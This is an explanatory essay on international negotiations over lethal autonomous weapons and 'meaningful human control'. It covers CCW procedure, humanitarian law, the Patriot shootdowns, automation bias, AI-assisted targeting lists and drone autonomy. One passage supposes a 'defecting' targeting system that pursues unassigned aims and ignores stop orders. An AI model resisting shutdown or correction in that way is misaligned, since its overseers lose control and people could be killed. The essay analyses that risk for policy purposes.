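# Meaningful human control in international negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons

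## What states are negotiating, and under which rules

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS in diplomatic documents, are weapons that find and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Much of the argument is about how well a commander or operator must understand such a weapon, and how much influence over it they must keep, to be responsible for what it hits. Many governments and campaigners call this "meaningful human control", though states have never agreed on a definition. As of early December 2026, the talks have produced a text without legal force, which an expert group adopted in September, and a November mandate to spend two more years on an instrument whose legal status is undecided.

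### What makes a weapon autonomous

An army unit can launch a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead, against enemy air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew sets a search area and loads a "target profile", in this case the signals that a certain type of military radar gives off. The munition circles over the area and compares the signals it detects with the profile. When one matches, it dives on the source, without anyone having chosen that particular radar. Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when, because the target rather than the user sets off the strike. Other loitering munitions may look identical from outside but are not autonomous in this sense,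 because an operator on the ground locates the target.

Diplomats use the term "critical functions" for the steps that an autonomous weapon takes over from its crew, which are identifying a target, selecting it for attack and engaging it. A munition that attacks radars, for example, identifies a signal from the right kind of radar, selects that radar, then dives and explodes. Many definitions name only selection and engagement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, finds that most are based on the capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone that flies its own route, or a missile that stays locked on a tank after a gunner has chosen it, does not count as an autonomous weapon under these definitions because a person still chooses the target. A person may be able to watch an autonomous weapon and stop it ("on the loop") or have no power to stop it ("out of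 the loop").

A weapon can have autonomous functions without artificial intelligence. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *What are LAWS?*, counts even landmines among the weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions, since an armed mine goes off without anyone deciding that it should. States have disagreed about whether the talks should cover such a broad range of weapons. Russia argued in 2018 that they should concern future systems with advanced AI, not the highly automated weapons already in service. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describe a late-night session in August 2019 at which the Russian delegation frustrated others by repeatedly insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of these weapons. States did generally agree that year to focus on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets.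 They also generally agreed that autonomy is a matter of degree, with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

### The treaty and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention itself contains general provisions, such as how states join and how they can add to it, while separate protocols hold the bans and restrictions. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that any party may propose another protocol, and supporters of a treaty have sought one on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

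States join each of the convention's protocols separately. In March 2025, the convention had 128 parties, 111 of which had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that ratified it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine are parties to the convention, but Iran and North Korea are not.

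The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a single government can block a proposal by objecting, even if a large majority supports it. At their November 2023 meeting, they instructed the expert group to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus too (United Nations, *Final report*, 2023). Objections can also block procedural decisions. At the same meeting, the parties failed to confirm their own rules of procedure because they had no consensus on them. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused three years later to accept the word "negotiate" in the group's next mandate, and the other states gave it up.

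One argument for the consensus rule is that states have less reason to stay away from a forum that cannot bind them against their will, and a ban on a weapon achieves little without the states most likely to use it. However, the rule also means that any text tends towards what the most reluctant state will accept.

States negotiating by consensus have nevertheless banned one weapon, blinding lasers, before armies used it. In 1986, at an international Red Cross conference, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The participants disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding soldiers with lasers,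 but the great majority wanted a specific rule anyway. (States have since had much the same disagreement about autonomous weapons.) By January 1995 the United States was the only delegation in the preparatory talks that opposed having a protocol at all.

Evidence that blinding lasers would soon be available helped change the US position. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a portable laser, advertising in its sales leaflet that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes, and an American rifle-mounted system was due to go into production. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry in July. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations on a ban. The parties adopted the protocol six weeks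 later, and it came into force in July 1998. The Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reproduces a statement from that time in which the ICRC called the protocol the first ban on a weapon before its deployment since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets.

The protocol on blinding lasers is only a partial precedent for autonomous weapons. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but lets armies keep the laser range-finders and target designators they relied on, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists the fact that nobody had yet fielded the banned weapon among the reasons full compliance was possible. Some autonomous weapons, however, have been in service for decades, so a comparable ban would have to pick out types that no major army yet depends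 on.

### The talks up to 2023

The CCW's parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party. Other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend as observers, but their presence also depends on consensus. On the last scheduled day of the May 2023 session, observers had to leave the room at Russia's insistence, the British organisation Article 36 reported in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023).

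The group first produced a list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. People must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. States should consider safeguards against hacking and against terrorists acquiring the weapons. Under the eleventh principle, human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. How much interaction that takes depends on "a range of factors", including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

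The principles do not prohibit any weapon, and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". But they do set a starting point that even opponents of a treaty accept, which is that a government cannot avoid responsibility for an unlawful strike by blaming the machine.

Progress after 2019 was slow. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group could not agree on conclusions in 2021. The group's 2022 report was brief. In May 2023 it concluded that states must not use lethal autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Article 36 rightly called this circular, because it restates the law without specifying which weapons cannot comply.

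In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more concrete task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group would meet for ten days a year and report to the 2026 Review Conference. "Elements" are parts of a text, and an "instrument" can be a binding protocol or a political declaration. This wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one draft the same text without either side conceding anything. It also postponed the hardest decision, whether the instrument would be binding, and states postponed that decision again after drafting ended in September 2026.

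### The law that already applies

Everyone in these talks accepts that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs autonomous weapons. Three of its duties matter most here, and the radar-hunting munition illustrates each.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, so it will very probably still be one when the munition detects it. A lorry becomes a military objective when an army uses it to carry ammunition, but it may stop being one the next day, and a target profile for "lorry" doesn't include how the vehicle is being used.

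Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A radar that is a lawful target on an empty hilltop may therefore be an unlawful one if it stands on the roof of a block of flats.

Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

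A person using an ordinary weapon makes these judgements about a particular target at a particular time, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them earlier. In the ICRC's reading, users must assess, when they activate the weapon, every strike it might carry out over the whole area and period in which it is active. This may be possible for a munition that searches a stretch of desert for twenty minutes, but probably not for one that spends a day over a city. States disagree about part of this reading, particularly whether the "attack" begins when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon selects its target.

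Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions (the campaign group is named after this article) also imposes a duty on states that have joined the protocol. When they develop or acquire a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that a system whose targeting changes through machine learning needs a new review each time it changes. Many states value these reviews, but each government conducts its own at its own discretion. Austria pointed out in 2019 that the reviews therefore do nothing to build a common international standard.

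Whether these duties are enough is what divides the governments, and the report of the November 2026 conference in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) shows three main positions:

- A majority, led there by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, holds that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting and wants a new binding treaty.
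- The United States prefers voluntary norms, meaning guidance on good practice that creates no new legal obligation.
- Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

### Unlawful attack, malfunction and defection

All three positions concern the lawfulness of attacks. Humanitarian lawyers ask for human control so that someone can judge the strike on the radar and call it off if a school bus pulls up next to it. Some AI researchers worry instead about whether people could stop armed systems that no longer obey them. Solving one of these problems may not solve the other.

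Suppose a commander sends the munition into a crowded district where the expected civilian deaths are out of all proportion to the value of one radar. The attack is unlawful even though the machine works exactly as built, and the commander is at fault. If the software instead mistakes an airport's weather radar for a military one, the result is a malfunction and a strike nobody wanted. Nothing in the munition resists correction, however, so an abort signal will end the attack if the abort link works and someone notices in time.

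A defecting system pursues an aim its commanders have not given it and continues after they order it to stop. A simple radar-hunting weapon could hardly do this, since it has no aims beyond its target profile. The possibility arises with far more general software, such as a system that plans operations and directs many drones at once. An abort signal may then fail even if the communications link works, because the order to stop has to pass through the system that is disregarding orders.

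A weapon's obedience to its operators does not determine whether its attacks are lawful, because a perfectly obedient weapon can be used to commit a war crime, and one that turns against its operators could, at least in principle, strike only military targets.

Some remedies apply both to weapons whose targets are uncertain and to weapons that might disobey. In a paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2019) called human supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" because users cannot be certain what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The ICRC did not give disobedience as a reason, and an off switch that is adequate for an unpredictable weapon may not work on one that disobeys.

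In the 2019 talks, India suggested treating the capability to learn by itself, or to redefine its mission independently, as a key characteristic of a lethal autonomous weapon. Costa Rica, Peru and others found that too restrictive. One of the guiding principles from the same year is that policy measures should not anthropomorphize these technologies. This is sensible where the aim is to keep responsibility with people, but it leaves negotiators with few terms to describe a weapon that keeps operating after it has been ordered to stop.

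## In, on and out of the loop: three kinds of weapon in use

Whether people can stop a weapon depends partly on what its designers let them do after it finds a target. Soldiers, diplomats and campaigners commonly distinguish three arrangements. A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only after someone approves that particular attack. A weapon with a person on the loop attacks unless someone stops it, and a weapon with people out of the loop attacks without anyone being able to stop it.

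### Where the labels come from

The three labels spread through *Losing Humanity* (2012), in which the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued for a ban on "killer robots". Military planners were already using some of these terms. The report quotes a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as machines carried them out, rather than "in the loop". Human Rights Watch turned these phrases into a classification of robotic weapons. A Pentagon directive issued the same month as the report has nearly equivalent categories, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

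In that classification, an out-of-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets without human input. Many people now use the phrase more loosely, for any weapon that nobody can call back, even if a person chose the target. Some drones in Ukraine fit one meaning but not the other.

Human Rights Watch also saw that a supervisor might have too little time to intervene. The American C-RAM gun shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, and the military writer Peter Singer estimated that its operator had half a second to override it. Germany's Mantis guns could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the soldier monitoring them was able to intervene. It classed these guns as "automatic" rather than fully autonomous, since they follow a preset routine against incoming munitions. But it wanted the ban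 to cover any weapon with supervision so limited that people are "effectively" out of the loop.

A single weapon can also have more than one mode. In 2010, South Korea installed sentry guns for testing along its border with North Korea. They detected people by heat and motion and fired only on a soldier's command, but an engineering journal reported that they also had an automatic mode. A weapon's label therefore depends on which mode the army is using at the time.

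### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has such a switch, and its shooting down of two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq is the best-documented test of human supervision over a weapon of this kind. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a computer that classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless the operator halts it. In both modes, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

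In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. At first the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, because the lower sky is crowded with aircraft that software can misidentify. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles that flew too fast for step-by-step human approval. Hawley argues that the war left the Army overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, and a specialist on the Army's later investigation told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

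Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge, had a fault that the two airmen did not know about. A Patriot air-defence crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched their computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and their screen showed one coming straight at them. They challenged it electronically, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

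The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the routes planners gave returning aircraft, and classification criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have. It also faulted firing doctrine and training. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

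The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command judged the crew less harshly, finding that they had fired within their rules of engagement.

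The battery was in a semi-automatic mode and needed a person's approval, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A person in the loop approved the system's error, so this was not strictly a failure of on-the-loop supervision.

Before the second shootdown, on 2 April, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch, but left the software in automatic mode. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18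 Hornet nearby and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Hornet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version. If Hawley is right, an officer caused the launch without meaning to approve it, and none of the three labels describes that well.

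The two accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor after launch, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, put more weight on how the Army had set up the whole system. The operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more oversight and control by operators. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended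 and none caused damage.

The board's figures show that a system can make very few errors per flight and still endanger friendly aircraft. Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But it engaged only eleven targets, so 18 per cent of those it fired at were friendly. Even with half as many errors, one engagement in ten would have been against a friendly aircraft. A crew that sees an alarm needs to know how often such alarms are false, and cannot work that out from the error rate per flight alone.

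CNAS points out that human supervisors were able to halt the batteries in 2003 before two mistakes became many. After the Hornet's loss, the US Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war. A fully autonomous version might have repeated the Tornado error, since Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. I find this a good argument for keeping people involved, though it is about preventing the next mistaken shot, not the current one. It also depends on the batteries holding fire when people withdraw permission.

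### Why people accept a machine's advice

Psychologists call the crew's error automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is unreliable or wrong in a particular case. A person may act on the system's bad advice, as the crew that attacked the Tornado did, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. They were not trained operators, and no lives depended on their answers,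 so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a soldier would err.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a more military task. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that teaches soldiers what a system can do, without showing them how it fails, might therefore increase over-reliance.

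Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that training can help but has limits. Since 2003 the Army has taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications. Yet similar incidents occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Part of the difficulty is staying attentive during a job that an Army general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that officials may claim human control when they have little more than "a warm body" at the console.

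Trusting the machine too little can be as harmful as trusting it too much. Hawley supports highly automated defence against a large salvo of missiles, where operators who insisted on checking every target would be overwhelmed. In other situations, the person is there to doubt the machine. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. CNAS uses the case to defend human judgement. Petrov had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and he knew something that the warning system did not take into account.

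### Machine-made target lists

Software that recommends targets gives people more time to decide than an air-defence alarm does, at least in principle. It only proposes a target, and a person decides whether to send an aircraft or missile, so the software is not itself an autonomous weapon. The person is in the loop, and the value of having them there depends on what they check before approving a target.

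In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their main sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) recounts that the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and that its list at one point reached as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man. According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", although the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

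The army rejected the account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. The army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

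Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that these accounts overlap more than they first appear to. In both, software gathers data and a person looks at the result. The accounts differ on how much analysis takes place in between. Outsiders cannot settle this difference. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, treats them as impossible to judge fully without access to the systems.

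If the officers' figures are right, a 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the entire list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours, so an army in a hurry has an obvious reason to prefer the quicker check. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm that the person is male, but hardly enough to learn why the program marked him.

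Use of such software has since grown. In 2025, NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. It also suggests which unit could strike a target and with what weapon. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was added to the system in late 2024, and that commanders can use the two together to generate and rank lists of targets.

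The United States used Maven widely in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about one every four minutes, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare some targets long before a war. A Bloomberg reporter told Democracy Now! that the pace was not due only to AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

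On the first day an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 170 people, most of them children. The evidence points first to outdated intelligence, though many commentators suspected AI. The site had once been part of a military base. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the military's official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database.

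It is unclear whether AI contributed. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Either way, people missed the error in several reviews. A reviewer who consults the same outdated record as the software will tend to reach the same conclusion, however long they take. Human approval is a much stronger check when the reviewer has a separate source of information.

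### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, jamming creates most of the pressure to remove people from the last part of an attack. Pilots steer many small attack drones by radio, using video from onboard cameras. A jammer drowns out the signal with noise on the same frequencies. The link is often weakest just before impact, because troops place jammers near what they want to protect and because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

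To counter jamming, Russia and Ukraine have both fitted some drones with a small computer that can follow an object in the camera image. The pilot marks a vehicle, and the drone steers towards it even if its link to the pilot fails. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A gain that large gives each side reason to adopt the technology whatever the other does, and the reason grows stronger as jamming improves.

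Jamming makes autonomy attractive, but both armies also counter jamming with drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. A jammer cannot interrupt the signal in the cable, so the pilot can keep control until impact. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

The operator's options change during the flight. Before launch, they can choose the search area and decide whether to enable automatic guidance. While the radio link works, they can steer the drone, pick a target or turn away. After marking a vehicle, they can usually still cancel if the link holds. Once the link fails, they cannot intervene, and the drone continues towards the vehicle even if an ambulance pulls up alongside or the crew climb out to surrender.

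Nobody can recall such a drone, so it is out of the loop in the everyday sense, but a person still chose its target, as with older guided missiles. That changes if the drone loses sight of the vehicle behind smoke and its software looks for another one. The software is then selecting a target, which is what *Losing Humanity* meant by "out of the loop". Until that moment, a drone with this software might look and behave the same as one without it. Whether either falls within the expert group's agreed characterisation is a separate question.

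### How long a veto takes

To stop an attack, a supervisor must notice a problem, judge that the attack should stop and send the command, and the weapon must carry it out before impact. As an illustration, if an alert operator takes two seconds to notice and five to judge, and sending and execution take one second each, the veto takes nine seconds. An operator at the end of a long shift would probably take longer.

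| Case | Time available | Left after a nine-second veto |
|---|---|---|
| C-RAM override | 0.5 seconds | None: 8.5 seconds too late |
| Mantis, from detection to firing | 4.5 seconds | None: 4.5 seconds too late |
| Patriot crew deciding on the Tornado | About 60 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Patriot missile already in flight | About 25 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Small drone, last 500 metres | 20 seconds | 11 seconds with a working link; no veto without one |

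The time for the Patriot missile assumes an average speed of one kilometre per second over 25 kilometres, the range FlightGlobal gives for the Tornado shootdown. The time for the drone assumes a speed of 25 metres per second.

A person cannot act in time against rockets and shells. The drone pilot has enough time but may have no link to the drone. The Patriot crew had enough time and a working control, but no reason to doubt what the screen showed. If they had spent a minute checking with another unit by radio, judging would have taken 60 seconds instead of five. The whole veto would then have taken 64 seconds, slightly more than they had.

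People can take far longer than this to notice and judge what a complicated machine is doing. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which CNAS examines, the first chain of failures took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover one closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover another that had stuck open. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Super Hornet from an American aircraft carrier. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw what was about to happen too late to prevent it.

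Where people would react too slowly, engineers can build in an automatic stop. In 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, and regulators then introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast. A weapon can likewise be designed not to attack after a set time or outside a set area. But CNAS notes that war has no regulator who can stop both sides at once, so each military would have to build limits into its own weapons.

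### What the labels capture and what they miss

The labels are most informative about what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is asleep or the link is down, a weapon with a human "in" the loop does not fire because it needs approval, while one with a human "on" the loop carries on because it stops only if vetoed. This difference matters even when the operators are equally skilled, and it matters more when communications are jammed.

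These labels are much less useful for judging the quality of a decision. The people who fired on the Tornado and an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name are both in the loop. So was Petrov, whose judgement was part of the chain that could have led to a nuclear response. The same label may not apply throughout an attack. A drone pilot may approve a target, supervise the approach for a few seconds and then lose all influence over it. A rule that requires a person "in the loop" would have to specify at which point, with what information and for how long.

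The labels remain useful to weapon designers, although some critics would drop them for these reasons. An engineer who has to keep a supervisor on the loop knows that the weapon needs a display the supervisor can understand, a link that survives jamming and an abort command that works in flight. The engineer must also decide whether the weapon continues, returns or destroys itself if the link fails, and that choice may matter more than the supervisor's skill. A commander cannot add any of this after launch.

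## The phrase "meaningful human control" and its rivals

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 because labels such as "in the loop" don't indicate whether a person knows enough to judge an attack and has time to change it. Many governments adopted the phrase, while others have preferred wordings that commit them to less.

### Where the phrase came from

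In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them using its own sensors, without asking anyone. It added that this would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. The minister and the note could both be right, because "human control" on its own can mean very little. Article 36 observed that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this is clearly not enough.

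The group asked for control over each individual attack. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target area, the reason for choosing each target and the weapon's likely effects. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and launched the weapon would have to answer for the outcome.

Three years later the group's managing partner, Richard Moyes, took a fuller list to the meeting of experts in Geneva. Article 36 (2016) proposed four "key elements" of human control:

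- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology: users can tell how the weapon will respond and understand how it works, and any failure is unlikely to cause harm.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome the commander wants, the technology, and the place where it will operate. This includes what the weapon will treat as a target, whether or not the commander intends it.
- Timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention.
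- Accountability to a certain standard, both for the commander and for the wider organisation that produces and maintains the technology.

Predictability in this sense depends on more than the machine. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that searches a larger area for longer is less predictable, and so less under control. Suppose a munition searches a square five kilometres wide for 20 minutes. If the commander widens the square to 20 kilometres and extends the search to three hours, it covers sixteen times as much ground for nine times as long. The software is the same, but the commander knows far less about what it will encounter. (Article 36 allowed that a large stretch of open sea may be easier to know than a small piece of land.)

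The case for the word "meaningful" rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, has no substantive control. "Meaningful" sets a minimum standard that such token approval does not meet. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described would probably not meet it either.

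Article 36 considered other adjectives and accepted that all of them would be vague until states defined the control they required. It preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" ties the standard to each context, while "effective" and "sufficient" tie it to an outcome. It also liked that "meaningful" suggests human meaning rather than an administrative or technical procedure.

The words "over individual attacks", which many later users dropped, are important because commanders must make separate legal judgements for each attack. An attack can include several strikes, but it must be limited in space and time. Otherwise a commander could let weapons search for and strike targets across a province for a week, call it a single attack, judge it once at the start and claim to have obeyed the law. Article 36 worried that autonomy would broaden the definition of an attack in this way, and that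 national weapon reviews would not prevent it because the reviewers would apply the same broad definition.

### Control over what, and how much

Once people began using the phrase without its ending, they meant different things by it. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes control over weapon systems, over their critical functions and over individual attacks. An army that tests a radar-hunting munition thoroughly and can switch it off has some control over the weapon. A person would have to choose the radar to control the munition's critical functions. Control over the attack requires someone to judge the strikes the munition might make at a particular place and time, even if it finds the radar by itself.

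Experts also disagreed on how much control was enough, and particularly on whether someone must be able to stop an attack. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) sets out three minimum conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics, proposed in 2014. The commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes. They must take an active mental part in the attack, with time to deliberate. They must have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting it.

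Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set a less demanding standard. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful. The army must also design and test the weapon, and train its operators, so that they can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre do not list an abort command as essential. Article 36 took a middle position, holding that a capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for a weapon that operates over a longer period. A munition without a radio link would therefore fail the academics' test, could pass Horowitz and Scharre's, and might pass Article 36's if its flight was short.

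*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control (2022)*, a University of Amsterdam study of statements and papers from 2013 to 2021, identifies five core elements: awareness, weaponeering (fitting the weapon to the target), control of the context, prediction and accountability. These overlap a good deal with Article 36's list, so the disagreement is more about how much of each element a weapon needs than about which elements matter.

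### Tracking and tracing

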